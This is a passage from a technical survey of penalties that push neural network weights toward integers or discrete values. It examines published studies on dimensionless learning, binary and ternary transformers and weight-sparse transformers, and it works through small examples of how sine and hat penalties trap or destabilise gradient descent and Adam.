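The clearest demonstration that a penalty can select a simple solution comes from physics. In *A Tutorial on Dimensionless Learning*, Gan and Xie (2025) train networks to find dimensionless numbers, which are products of powers of measured quantities in which all the units cancel. One example is the Reynolds number, which engineers use to predict when flow in a pipe becomes turbulent.

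Their main test uses invented data with seven measured quantities and four basic units. Standard dimensional analysis then gives three independent dimensionless groups, Π₁, Π₂ and Π₃, and the network has to find the combination that predicts the output. Its first layer computes

log Π = γ₁ log Π₁ + γ₂ log Π₂ + γ₃ log Π₃

and four small hidden layers turn the result into a prediction. Gan and Xie generated 100 data points using γ = [1, 1, 0] and the formula 2 + Π + 2Π².

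The data cannot determine the overall size of γ. If the first layer learns [c, c, 0] for any nonzero c, it computes Π to the power c, and the hidden layers can learn to undo the power, so all these values of γ fit equally well. Without a penalty, different training runs ended at scattered points near the line [c, c, 0], such as [0.987, 1.023, −0.015] and [−0.756, −0.743, 0.012].

Gan and Xie then added a penalty equal to λ times the distance from each γ to the nearest multiple of 0.5 between −3 and 3. Within that range, this is the hat penalty with a grid spacing of 0.5, a rare case of a periodic penalty used for interpretability instead of compression. It applies only to the three γs, not to the hidden-layer weights.

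The second of those scattered solutions shows how the penalty and the task loss interact. Its distances from the grid are 0.244, 0.243 and 0.012, for a total of about 0.5. The nearest target for −0.756 is −1, but for −0.743 it is −0.5, so the penalty alone would pull the two coefficients apart. That would raise the task loss, because the fit is good only when they are equal. Moving both along the line to −1 or to −0.5 lowers the penalty without harming the fit. With the penalty, the solutions gathered at three points on the line: [−1, −1, 0], [−0.5, −0.5, 0] and [0.5, 0.5, 0]. Gan and Xie report no loss of predictive accuracy.

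This is the valley that Krogh and Hertz described for weight decay, but here the penalty selects points with round coordinates. The penalty works in this case because the line passes through grid points. If the true direction were [1, 0.7, 0], the only point on the line within the allowed range whose coordinates are all multiples of 0.5 would be the origin, where the prediction fails. The penalty would then have to distort the answer, perhaps to [1.5, 1, 0]. Gan and Xie generated their data from a direction with integer coordinates, so their test could not reveal this problem.

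The penalty also selects a nearby simple solution rather than the simplest one. All three clusters are correct, but a reader who got [−1, −1, 0] from one run and [0.5, 0.5, 0] from another would have to know that they describe the same law. With two dimensionless numbers, the equivalent solutions fill a plane instead of a line. Gan and Xie generated data from [1, 1, 0] and [2, 0, 1], and the plane through these also contains [1, −1, 1] and [1, 0, 0.5]. They welcome the variety of simple forms that the penalty then produces, but a person still has to decide which form is meaningful.

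Integer coefficients in one layer don't guarantee integer exponents in the whole formula, either. The three groups in the main example have exponents such as 0.259 and 0.376, so even the simple solution [1, 1, 0] raises the first four measured quantities to the powers 0.524, 0.435, 1.510 and 0.711. Gan and Xie note that starting from groups with integer exponents can make the result easier to interpret.

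Noise makes the round numbers less trustworthy. When the data contained 12% noise, runs without the penalty scattered widely, while runs with a penalty weight of 0.12 clustered near the true direction. At 20% noise, 20 runs with the same penalty weight split into two clusters, one accurate and one inaccurate. The inaccurate solutions look as tidy as the accurate ones, so tidiness is not evidence that a solution is right. Gan and Xie sensibly recommend telling them apart by how well each fits the data. They also acknowledge a significant gap between results on controlled test cases like these and on real experimental data.

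### Weights of 0 and 1 as patterns

In the physics example, a person reads three coefficients. In *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, Pinto and Paquette (2025) tried to make every learned weight of a network readable. Their network detects students who "game the system" in algebra software, for example by guessing repeatedly or requesting hints until the software reveals the answer. The data came from 59 students over a school year, and an expert had labelled about 7% of some 10,000 short sequences of actions as gaming.

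The network slides small grids of weights, called filters, along each sequence. A filter covers three consecutive actions and has one weight for each feature of each action, such as "asked for help" or "gave a similar answer". To push the weights toward 0 or 1, Pinto and Paquette added a penalty proportional to

|w² − w|

which is zero at 0 and 1 and reaches 0.25 halfway between them. It is not periodic, since it keeps growing outside that range.

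A filter matches when every feature with a weight of 1 is present, and features with a weight of 0 don't matter. The network classifies the input as gaming when any filter matches. Pinto and Paquette removed all other learned weights from the final network, so the filters contain everything it has learned. The network is close to a logical formula, and other researchers have read such formulas directly from the integer weights of logic networks.

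Three more penalties on the filters limited the number of 1s per action, allowed only one type of submission per action, and ruled out combinations that cannot occur in the data. When the penalty toward 0 and 1 started too early, the weights had difficulty changing even when the loss was high, so Pinto and Paquette introduced it last. Training still stalled eventually, so they restarted it 50 times, collected the useful filters from every round, removed duplicates and redundant filters, and kept the best 132.

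On new data, the network's agreement with the expert's labels was 0.319, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A set of 13 patterns that researchers had written with an expert's help scored 0.330, and an older machine-learning model scored 0.218. The constrained network was therefore nearly as accurate as the readable patterns, but all three had modest accuracy. About two thirds of the sequences that the network flagged were not gaming.

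To assess readability, Pinto and Paquette compared the learned filters with the expert patterns by counting how many 0s and 1s they would have to flip to turn one into the other. The average was 13.5 flips, slightly more than the average between two of the network's own filters (12.9). The network reproduced none of the expert patterns, and only three filter-pattern pairs were within five flips. Its filters required 12 features on average, compared with about 5 for the expert patterns. In total, the network contains roughly 1,600 conditions, while the expert set has fewer than 100.

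This comparison measures whether the network reasons like the expert, not whether people can follow its reasoning. A person can read any one of its filters accurately, because the filter does exactly what it appears to do, but it is unknown whether teachers could use 132 of them to predict the network's decisions. Pinto and Paquette plan two experiments to test this. In one, people will predict the output for a given input, and in the other, they will say how an input would have to change to reverse the output. Pinto and Paquette have not yet measured how much each constraint contributes to readability, so it isn't clear how much comes from the weights being 0 or 1.

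Much of this interpretability probably comes from the inputs. Experts had already turned the raw software logs into named yes-or-no features, and Pinto and Paquette list the need for such features as a limitation. Madsen and Johansen's arithmetic units have the same advantage, since their weights of −1, 0 and 1 apply to numbers whose meaning the user already knows.

### Binary and ternary transformers

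In most layers of a transformer, the weights multiply internal quantities that nobody has named. Discrete weights might still help if they led the network to learn a simpler method. Li (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, tested this on adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113, a task that researchers already understood well.

Earlier research had shown how an ordinary one-layer transformer does this. It turns each number into an angle, as on a clock face with 113 hours, adds the angles using trigonometric identities, and converts the result back to a number. Angles start again from zero after a full turn, as the remainder does at 113. This is a strange way to add whole numbers, and Li hoped that a network with discrete weights might find a more direct method that people could recognise more easily.

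Li's transformer had the same dimensions as the one in the earlier work, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. In the binary version, each weight became −1 or 1, depending on whether it was below or above its layer's average. In the ternary version, Li divided each weight by the layer's average absolute weight, rounded the result and limited it to −1, 0 or 1. Li trained both versions with straight-through estimation rather than an integer penalty.

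Both versions learned the task, apparently with a method based on angles. Like the ordinary transformer, they used numerical codes for the input numbers that varied periodically, with a few dominant frequencies, and they showed grokking, in which a network fits its training examples first and succeeds on new ones only later. The binary network was harder to analyse than the ordinary one, because its frequencies were noisier and simple formulas explained less of its neurons' behaviour. The ternary network fell between the two. Li took the results as evidence against using binary or ternary networks as a more interpretable alternative for language models.

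An important limitation, which Li acknowledges, is that the first and last layers kept continuous weights because training failed when they were binary. The first layer converts the input numbers into internal codes, and the last converts the result into an answer. Together they have about 29,000 weights, and the periodic codes appear in the first layer. The discrete layers may therefore have used angles mainly because a continuous layer supplied them. A network with discrete weights throughout might learn differently, if it could be trained.

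Li also did not establish exactly which method the networks learned. Ordinary transformers can solve this task in more than one way using angles, and the periodic codes alone do not show which way a network uses. A single toy task is also a narrow basis for a conclusion about language models, although this one was a favourable place to look because arithmetic with remainders has simple discrete solutions.

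Li also argues on theoretical grounds that a binary network is unlikely to learn a better method, since an ordinary network can copy any binary network by using the same weights. This argument is weaker than it sounds because training doesn't search through everything a network could represent, and a restriction can help by excluding complicated solutions that training would otherwise find. For example, an ordinary transformer can copy any transformer whose weights are mostly zero, yet training with mostly zero weights produces simpler mechanisms.

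Results on modular addition are also weak evidence about transformers designed to be discrete from the start. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts human-readable programs from one such architecture, the Discrete Transformer.

### Few connections or simple weights

The best evidence that restricting weights makes transformers easier to interpret comes from the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each layer to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also restricted the neurons' outputs so that about a quarter were nonzero at any point.

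Gao and colleagues compared these sparse models with ordinary ones on 20 simple Python code tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of each model that could still do the task. In the sparse model, this part had about one-sixteenth as many connections as in an ordinary model with the same overall prediction loss.

Neurons with fewer connections are easier to interpret. If a neuron has three inputs, a person can look at what each one represents and work out how the neuron combines them. A person can't do this with hundreds of inputs, even if every weight is 1. Ordinary models also have what the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability articles, calls interference weights. Because many components share the same limited internal channels, two unrelated components can appear strongly connected. Leo Gao writes in the post *the difference between activation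 sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that forcing most weights to zero is a very straightforward way to rule out such connections.

Rounding to −1, 0 and 1 removes far fewer connections. Under Li's ternary rule, a weight becomes zero only if its absolute value is less than half the layer's average absolute weight. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 31% become zero, so a neuron with 128 inputs keeps about 88. The binary rule removes none. Keeping so many connections may partly explain why Li's networks were no easier to interpret, though Li did not test this. A periodic penalty doesn't favor zero either, because it is equally low at −1, 0 and 1.

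Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights in sparse models have a meaning of their own. They set one weight to zero and recorded where in a large text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python rules to describe those places. To pass, a rule had to meet two thresholds: restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to repair at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else had to repair at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on ten fresh samples.

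One weight in the sparse Python model matters almost exclusively at the words "import" and "from". In the same model, a neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights. According to the rules, these include separate weights for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Such cases are a minority even in the sparse Python model, where 15% of the nonzero weights passed the test, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model. Those two models differ in many ways besides sparsity. A fairer comparison is between two models with the same architecture, trained on the same collection of simple stories. In the sparse one, 9.6% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5% in the ordinary one. The rules can only refer to nearby words, so the method may miss weights with a clear but more abstract role. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also stress that a rule describes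 when a weight matters but not what it computes.

Gao and colleagues estimate that the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Interpreting each of three circuits by hand took a researcher about a day, even though the team chose circuits that looked simple. They also call circuit size "only a proxy" for interpretability. Drori, whose replication produced the model-story pair, confirmed the main results but also presented evidence in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) that the small circuits may not reflect what the full model computes, even if they do the task and are easy to read.

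Neither Gao and colleagues nor Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used an integer penalty, so their results don't show whether making the remaining weights integers would also help. It might, since a neuron with three inputs and weights of 1, 1 and −1 is easier to describe than one with weights of 0.83, 1.21 and −0.94. But Gao and colleagues found that some of their neurons carry information in how strongly they respond, not only in whether they respond. In the circuit that counts nested lists, for example, the strength of one signal represents the depth. Integer weights would not remove this difficulty, because a sum of graded signals is still graded when every weight is 1.

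## Why periodic penalties trap and destabilise gradient descent

A periodic penalty can disrupt training in two ways. It can trap a weight near an integer that suits the task badly, or it can add so much curvature to the loss that steps of ordinary size repeatedly overshoot the minimum. Smaller steps fix the overshooting but not the trapping.

One weight is enough to show both. Take a gentler bowl than before, with curvature 1 and its lowest point at 2.3, and add the sine penalty:

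F(w) = ½(w − 2.3)² + λ sin²(πw)

The weight starts at 0. Since 2 is the integer nearest to 2.3, a successful run ends close to 2. The figures in this and the other small examples below are calculated directly from the formulas, not taken from published experiments.

### Where the weight stops

The task loss pulls the weight up with strength 2.3 − w, and the penalty pulls it back with strength λπ sin(2πw). With λ = 0.1, the penalty's pull never exceeds 0.31, so the weight climbs from 0 past 1 and stops at about 2.1. With λ = 1, the penalty's pull can reach 3.14, which is more than the task loss's initial pull of 2.3. The weight still leaves 0, because the penalty's slope is zero there, but it stops at 0.12, where both pulls equal 2.18.

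| λ | Number of local minima | Where the weight stops | Task loss there | Integer after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 2.16 | 0.009 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.11 | 0.019 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 2.04 | 0.033 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.13 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.12 | 2.37 | 0 |

These stopping points assume very small steps. Up to λ = 0.3, a stronger penalty brings the weight closer to 2, as intended. At about λ = 0.33, the stopping point jumps to near 1, and at about λ = 0.65 it jumps to near 0.

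Both the task loss and the penalty are lower at 2.01 than at 0.12, so the last row is not a compromise between them. The sum F is 2.51 at 0.12 and only 0.04 at 2.01. Gradient descent misses the better point because F rises in between.

Structural engineers encountered trapping before compression researchers did. Shin, Gurdal and Griffin, in *A Penalty Approach for Nonlinear Optimization with Discrete Design Variables*, used a sine penalty to choose the sizes of steel bars and similar parts from a list of available ones. Their program first searched for the best continuous sizes, then switched on the penalty. For a three-bar frame, switching it on early gave a design weighing 3.18 in their units. Waiting until the continuous search had nearly finished gave 3.04, the true optimum for the listed sizes. For a ten-bar frame, the earlier start made the design about 0.9% heavier.

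Shin and colleagues also found that some variables got stuck halfway between two listed sizes, especially when the penalty was strong, because the sine has zero slope there. Their remedy was to remove the penalty temporarily so that the original objective determined which way the variables moved. Plain gradient descent does move weights away from a midpoint, because the penalty peaks there, but it can be slow. With a flat task loss, λ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, a weight that starts 0.001 from the midpoint needs about 240 steps to get 0.1 away.

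### The condition for a single minimum

If the sum has only one minimum, there is nowhere to get trapped. For a bowl of curvature a, the curvature of the sum is

F″(w) = a + 2π²λ cos(2πw)

It is smallest at the midpoints between integers, where the cosine is −1 and the curvature is a − 2π²λ. If that is zero or more, the slope of F never decreases as w grows, so it crosses zero only once. The sum therefore has a single minimum, wherever the bottom of the bowl lies, if

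a ≥ 2π²λ

With a = 1, this means λ can be at most about 0.051.

The table also shows only one minimum at λ = 0.1, although 2π²λ is then 1.97, which is above the limit. Exceeding the limit creates extra minima only for some positions of the bowl. If the best task value were 2.5 instead of 2.3, λ = 0.1 would give two minima, at 2.20 and 2.80, and a weight increasing from 0 would stop at 2.20.

Physicists know this formula from the study of friction. In the Prandtl–Tomlinson model, which Vanossi, Manini and colleagues describe in *Modeling friction* (2011), a spring drags a fine tip over a crystal surface with evenly spaced bumps. The spring plays the part of the task loss, and the bumps play the part of the penalty. The tip slides smoothly if

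4π²U₀/(Ka²) < 1

where K is the stiffness of the spring, a is now the distance between bumps and U₀ is half their height. *Solid lubrication by wet-transferred solution-processed graphene flakes* (2023) uses the full height, which turns 4π² into 2π². With bumps of height λ one unit apart, this is the condition above. When the spring is softer, the tip sticks in one hollow, then slips to the next. *Controlling Microscopic Friction through Mechanical Oscillations* (2011) adds that with a soft spring the tip has several resting places only at certain moments of the drag, just as λ = 0.1 traps a weight only for some best task values.

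The comparison also helps describe training, where the best value for one weight keeps moving as the other weights change. This drags the bowl along like the spring. Under a strong penalty, the weight tends to lag behind and then jump, and where it ends up depends on its history.

Friction research also suggests two ways a trapped weight might escape. A tip with enough momentum can skip several hollows, and heat can shake it over a bump, though the rate of such jumps falls exponentially with the bump's height. Many optimisers use momentum, and the noise from small random batches acts somewhat like heat. If roughly the same exponential law holds for a network, a modest increase in λ could undo most of the benefit of that noise.

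### What a safe penalty leaves undone

A sine penalty that satisfies the condition never traps, but it also never brings a weight very close to an integer. Suppose the best task value is a distance d from the nearest integer, with d below 0.5, and the weight stops at a distance x. The two pulls balance there:

a(d − x) = λπ sin(2πx)

Since sin(2πx) is at most 2πx, the right side is at most 2π²λx, which under the condition is at most ax. So d − x is at most x, which means x is at least d/2. A penalty weak enough to be safe everywhere therefore moves the weight at most halfway to the integer.

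In the example, d is 0.3, and the safe penalty leaves the weight at 2.16. To bring it within 0.01 of 2, λ would have to be about 1.47, or 29 times the safe limit. A sine penalty with a fixed λ can therefore bring weights close to integers only at the risk of creating traps.

The hat penalty avoids part of this dilemma because its slope doesn't shrink near the integer. With a slope of 0.5, it lets the weight climb from 0 past 1 and then holds it at exactly 2. Any slope from 0.3 up to just under 0.8 does the same. But this range depends on the weight's best value for the task. If that is 2.7, a hat with a slope of 0.5 stops the weight at 2.2, and the final rounding gives 2 although 3 is closer to 2.7. The range also scales with the curvature of the bowl, which differs greatly between directions in a real network, so a single λ will be too weak for some weights and will trap others.

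In *PARQ*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection to hat-like, W-shaped penalties. They write that if a weight starts in the wrong valley, gradient-based methods have difficulty moving it over the hill in the middle. They therefore want a penalty that keeps the hat's sharp corners but is convex, so that there is no hill to cross.

### Steps that become too large

On the plain bowl in the example, gradient descent converges with any step size below 2. At an integer, the sine penalty adds 2π²λ to the curvature, and the limit becomes

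η < 2/(a + 2π²λ)

With λ = 1, that is 2/20.7, or about 0.096. The penalty has made the largest safe step about 21 times smaller.

Going slightly over the limit causes a small, permanent oscillation. With λ = 1 and η = 0.1, a weight that starts at 2.3 moves close to 2, then drifts into a cycle between about 1.95 and 2.09. At η = 0.5, the weight starting at 0 moves to 1.15, 0.45, 0.93, 2.27, 0.73 and 3.08, with no sign of settling. F has seven minima, one near each integer from −1 to 5, but all are too sharply curved for the weight to converge to them at this step size.

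Even so, the weight stays bounded, whereas on a plain bowl that is too steep it would run off to infinity. The penalty's slope never exceeds λπ, so for step sizes up to 1 the bowl keeps the weight within about 3.14 of 2.3 in this example. In a training run, the loss would probably stay noisy and too high, which is easy to mistake for ordinary noise from random batches. Networks trained with rounded weights can also oscillate, but for a different reason.

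Finer grids lower the limit on the step size. With 15 levels between −1 and 1 and λ = 1, the step size must stay below about 0.002.

Large steps can move a weight out of a trap, but they do not reliably prevent trapping. In the run at η = 0.5, the weight reaches 2.27 on the fourth step, very near the best task value, and moves away again on the fifth. The steps could start large and shrink later, but in this example the final integer would depend on where the weight happened to be when the steps became small enough.

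In a network, the penalty adds its curvature to the task's. When all weights sit at integers, the sine penalty adds exactly 2π²λ in every direction, including the steepest one. Cohen and colleagues' small classifier trained right at its curvature limit of 200, so a sine penalty with λ = 1 would push it about 10% over. Training can often lower the task's curvature in response, but the penalty's own curvature falls only if the weights move away from the integers, which defeats the penalty's purpose. Too much curvature may be part of the reason Naumov and colleagues' classifier lost most of its accuracy at large penalty amplitudes, though they did not measure it.

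### Many weights

With several weights, a strong penalty creates a minimum near every combination of grid values. Each combination is at the centre of a box that extends 0.25 to either side along every weight. On the faces of the box, the sine penalty pulls inward with its full strength of λπ. If that exceeds the slope of the task loss everywhere in the region, the lowest point in the box can't be on a face, so it is a local minimum inside the box. Gradient descent that starts inside the box and takes small steps cannot leave it.

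Twenty weights with three grid values each have 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. A small network layer has thousands of weights.

The search is hard because the weights interact. If they did not, one could test three values for each weight separately, 60 tests in all. In Nagel and colleagues' two-weight rounding problem, for example, the best values were 2.4 and 1.4, but the best integers were 2 and 2.

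Now suppose gradient descent starts with weights of 2.4 and 1.4, and any of the periodic penalties is added to the task loss. Both weights are 0.4 above an integer, so the penalty pushes both down equally. The task loss has the same gradient for both weights, so it pulls both back equally. The weights therefore always move by the same amount, for every λ and every way of changing λ over time, and the only integers they can approach are 2 and 1. They can't reach the better pair, 2 and 2, unless random noise makes them move by different amounts.

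The task curvature a is zero along flat directions, like those that Lanzillotta and Hofmann measured, so the condition a ≥ 2π²λ fails there for every positive λ. If a flat direction changes only one weight, the resulting traps are harmless because the task loss is the same at each of them. If it changes many weights together, as in Gan and Xie's physics example, the weights may settle at a point where only some are integers, even though a point where all are integers lies further along.

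In the paper on WaveQ, the sine penalty with a learned period, Elthakeb and colleagues prove that as λ shrinks to zero, the global minima of the combined loss approach whichever of the task's best solutions have the smallest penalty. An integer penalty is supposed to select solutions this way, but the theorem concerns global minima, and gradient descent finds local ones. They acknowledge that global minima aren't what matters in practice and offer the result as a proof of concept. When they trained a network from scratch with a constant λ, the weights stayed close to their starting values.

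Changing the shape of the penalty doesn't remove the problem entirely. Taner and colleagues define a spurious stationary point as a place where a penalty's slope is zero although the weights do not have the desired form. The sine penalty has such points midway between integers, while several of their penalties provably have none. But their two-valued penalty is zero at every pattern of signs, such as (1, −1, 1) or (−1, −1, 1), and most patterns are wrong for any given task. When they used it to recover a vector of 100 entries, each 1 or −1, from fewer equations than unknowns, the result depended on the starting point, and they allowed up to ten random starts.

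### The pull toward zero

For small weights, sin(πw) is close to πw, so the sine penalty becomes

λ sin²(πw) ≈ λπ²w² = (2π²λ) · w²/2

This is ordinary weight decay with a strength of 2π²λ, so a value of λ that looks small can produce strong decay by the usual standards. With λ = 0.01, the weight decay is about 0.2, roughly 2,500 times the value that Krogh and Hertz used in their pronunciation test.

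When the penalty pulls weights toward integers, nearly all of them start closer to 0 than to any other integer. A common scheme for ReLU layers draws the initial weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs. With 512 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.0625, so a weight would have to start more than eight standard deviations above 0 to be closer to 1. The penalty therefore pulls practically every weight toward 0, which would remove its connection. To reach 1, a weight needs a gradient from the task loss that outweighs the penalty's gradient until the weight passes 0.5.

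The task's pull may itself depend on the weights being large enough. Consider two weights in a row that multiply an input of 1, with a target output of 1:

L(w₁, w₂) = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

The task loss and the integer penalty are both zero at w₁ = w₂ = 1, so the two do not conflict. Without a penalty, gradient descent that starts with both weights at 0.1 reaches this solution. With λ = 0.1, both weights go to 0 instead. At the start, the task pulls each weight up with a strength of 0.099, while the penalty pulls it down with a strength of 0.185. The task's pull on each weight is proportional to the other weight, so it weakens as both shrink. Both weights would have to start above about 0.32 to escape.

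The point (0, 0) becomes a trap when λ exceeds 1/(2π²), or about 0.051. Deeper networks should be more vulnerable because the slope for each weight contains a product of several other weights, all small at the start.

This problem mostly doesn't show up in compression experiments. If the grid spacing is 0.05 and the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.0625, the weights start scattered around several grid points, and the penalty pulls only some of them to zero. Many of these experiments also start from a pretrained network. A researcher who trains from scratch on a grid of −1, 0 and 1 to make the weights readable has neither advantage.

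The penalty also resembles weight decay near other integers, with the distance to the integer in place of w. Jin and colleagues argue against smooth penalties in general because, close to a target, such a penalty acts like a squared distance, which shrinks the gap without producing exact discrete values.

### Why Adam can magnify a weak penalty

With Adam, a penalty with a small λ can still move a weight by nearly the full learning rate at each step. This happens when the task loss's gradient for that weight fades to zero, so that Adam's running averages m and v contain only the penalty's gradient. λ then cancels when Adam divides m by √v.

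If the task loss is flat and λ = 0.000001, plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 moves a weight at 0.25 by about 0.000000003 per step. Adam with the same step size moves it by about 0.001 per step, so it gets close to 0 in roughly 250 steps.

*Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization* (2021) makes both parts of this argument about a penalty on squared weights. In its model, the data loss has zero slope for some weights, so only the penalty's slope, λw, acts on them. It also proves that the ratio of m to √v is bounded, so the step size limits how far a weight can move in one update, however large the slopes are.

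The best experimental evidence comes from *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mehta, Kim and Theobalt, 2018). The paper first reports a simulation of a single number with random task slopes, whose typical size started at 0.001 and fell to 0.00001 after 100 steps. Adam with a squared-weight penalty in the loss shrank the number faster than plain gradient descent with the same kind of penalty or Adam with weight decay applied outside its division, even when the penalty weight was small.

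They then trained image classifiers with seven convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Adam with a penalty weight of 0.0001 switched off about 70% of the filters, the groups of weights that detect particular features. Plain gradient descent switched off none at a similar test error. Adam switched off 40% when weight decay was applied outside the division, and between 0 and 3%, depending on the measure, when the penalty was removed.

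Mehta and colleagues attribute the effect partly to filters that respond to few images. The task loss gives such a filter a gradient only when one of those images comes up, while the penalty acts at every step. Training with Adam also tends to produce more of these filters, so Adam's division by √v is only part of the cause. AMSGrad, a variant of Adam in which large past gradients affect √v for longer, provides evidence for the role of √v. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, 13% of the filters switched off with AMSGrad, compared with 47% with Adam.

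The sine penalty acts as weight decay near zero, so it should have much the same effect on small weights, although Mehta and colleagues did not test periodic penalties. Whether this is harmful depends on why the task's slopes are small. If the network has fitted its data and the remaining freedom in its weights doesn't matter, a weak penalty that quickly moves them to integers is useful. If a neuron responds only to rare examples, the penalty can lock its weights at the wrong integers before those examples appear.

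The magnification is rarely total, because random batches keep the task's slopes fluctuating, which keeps √v up even when the slopes average zero. If the slopes vanish, √v still takes about 9,000 steps to fall to a hundredth of its former value at Adam's default setting. A weak penalty may therefore seem to do nothing for a long time and then take over without any change in λ.

One could subtract an integer penalty's slope from the weights outside Adam's division, as Loshchilov and Hutter did with weight decay. A small λ would then have a small effect. They tested only weight decay, so the benefit for periodic penalties is a plausible guess. The change would not remove traps, which depend on the penalty's slope relative to the task loss's slope.

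### When the period is learned as well

WaveQ introduces a further source of instability, because gradient descent adjusts the spacing of the grid along with the weights. A number β for each layer, rounded up, gives the layer's bits per weight, leaving out the sign. Elthakeb and colleagues compared three versions of the penalty on a weight, with k = 0, 1 or 2:

λ sin²(πw(2^β − 1)) / 2^(kβ)

A second term, proportional to β, rewards layers for using fewer bits.

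The denominator matters because β sits in an exponent. Differentiating the sine part with respect to β gives a slope of at most

λπ ln 2 · |w| · 2^((1−k)β)

plus a smaller term from the denominator when k is 1 or 2. For a weight of about 0.5 and λ = 1, the formula gives these maximum slopes:

| Version | β = 2 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 4.4 | 279 |
| k = 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| k = 2 | 0.27 | 0.004 |

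Without a denominator, the slope grows rapidly as the grid gets finer, so a step size that works at 2 bits moves β much too far at 8 bits. With k = 2, the slope nearly vanishes at 8 bits, so β hardly responds to the weights. Elthakeb and colleagues found regions of vanishing or exploding gradients in these two versions and chose k = 1, the only version without such regions.

Their choice also keeps the push on the weights about equally strong at every β, but the curvature still grows with β. With k = 1 and λ = 1, the curvature at a grid point is 44 for β = 2 and about 5,000 for β = 8, so the largest stable step for the weights falls from about 0.045 to 0.0004. A layer that learns to use more bits can therefore become unstable at a step size that was stable before.

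The formula has another problem at β = 0, where 2^β − 1 is zero and the sine term vanishes for every weight. The bit term, which penalizes larger bit widths, is also at its minimum there, so the penalty alone is lowest when it no longer pushes weights toward discrete values. Elthakeb and colleagues weight the sine term more heavily than the bit term, so that a bit width can be tested during training before the bit term lowers it. In their tests on two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-18, the learned widths stayed between 2 and 8 bits.

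## Keeping the penalty weak

A small λ is the simplest protection against both trapping and overshooting. The hope, as with weak weight decay, is that a slight penalty can select among equally good weight settings without harming the task. In the SinReQ paper, Elthakeb and colleagues cite in support earlier experiments in which large networks had many local minima with nearly the same test error, but those experiments don't show that any of these minima lie near integers.

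### What happens as λ shrinks to zero

The WaveQ theorem of Elthakeb and colleagues makes this hope precise. Let L be the task loss and R the penalty, both continuous and never negative, and suppose that L grows without bound as the weights grow in any direction. Let m be the lowest value of L, and μ the lowest penalty among the weight settings where L = m. Then, as λ goes to zero, the global minima of L + λR can only approach settings where L = m and R = μ.

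The proof takes four steps.

1. Let x be a global minimum of the sum, and let y be one of the settings with L = m and R = μ. The sum at x is no higher than at y, so L(x) + λR(x) ≤ m + λμ.
2. L(x) is at least m, so R(x) is at most μ. R(x) is at least zero, so L(x) is at most m + λμ.
3. As λ goes to zero, L(x) therefore falls to m. Since L is large far from the origin, these minima stay in a bounded region, so some sequence of them approaches a limit.
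4. By continuity, L equals m at the limit, and R is at most μ there. No setting with L = m has a penalty below μ, so R equals μ.

Step 2 also holds when λ is not tiny, so the task loss at a global minimum exceeds the best possible value by at most λμ. If one of the task's best settings is all integers, then μ is zero, and for every positive λ the global minima are exactly the all-integer settings with the lowest task loss. In that case, the only reason to keep λ small is to help gradient descent find these minima.

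If μ is above zero, the theorem is weaker than it seems. In the running example, the task has a single best value, 2.4. As λ shrinks, the global minimum approaches 2.4, so in the limit the penalty has no effect. If 0.9 and 2.4 were equally good for the task, a very weak penalty would favour 0.9 but would not move it to 1. Elthakeb and colleagues themselves advise against reducing the penalty's strength much in practice.

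The assumption that L grows in every direction also fails for ReLU networks, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the network's output unchanged. Adding a little weight decay to the task loss fixes this.

### Two weights that should add up to 1

A task with two weights shows when training reaches the global minima and when it misses them:

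L(w₁, w₂) = (w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

The task loss is zero on the line where the weights add up to 1. On that line, the sine penalty is highest at (0.5, 0.5) and zero at integer pairs such as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1). The line is infinitely long, which violates the theorem's assumption, but step 2 of the proof still applies. Since μ is zero, those integer pairs are the only global minima for every positive λ.

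Suppose that training starts near (0.5, 0.5). The curvature of the sum at that point is

- −2π²λ when one weight rises and the other falls by the same amount
- 4 − 2π²λ when both weights rise or fall together

The first is negative for every λ, so any small difference between the weights grows. The second is positive when λ is below 2/π² (about 0.203). In that range, the task loss holds the sum of the weights near 1 while the penalty separates them, and they end at (1, 0) or (0, 1). Two weights that start exactly equal stay equal and settle at (0.5, 0.5), but random noise would normally separate them.

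When λ is above 0.203, the weights can also move together toward (0, 0) or (1, 1), both of which fail the task. Neither point has a minimum near it until λ exceeds 1/π, or about 0.318, so between the two thresholds the weights still separate eventually.

With λ = 0.1 or 0.25, small steps from (0.40, 0.41) lead to (0, 1). With λ = 0.5, the weights stop at about (0.16, 0.16), which rounds to (0, 0) and gives a task loss of 1. Whether a penalty this strong fails also depends on the starting point. It works from (0.40, 0.50), because the larger initial difference has time to grow before the weights fall together.

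### How long a weak penalty takes

A weak penalty also takes longer to push weights to integers. With λ = 0.01 and a step size of 0.1, the weights that start at (0.40, 0.41) add up to almost exactly 1 after about ten steps. They then take about 420 more steps to get within 0.005 of (0, 1). With λ = 0.0001, this second stage takes about 42,000 steps.

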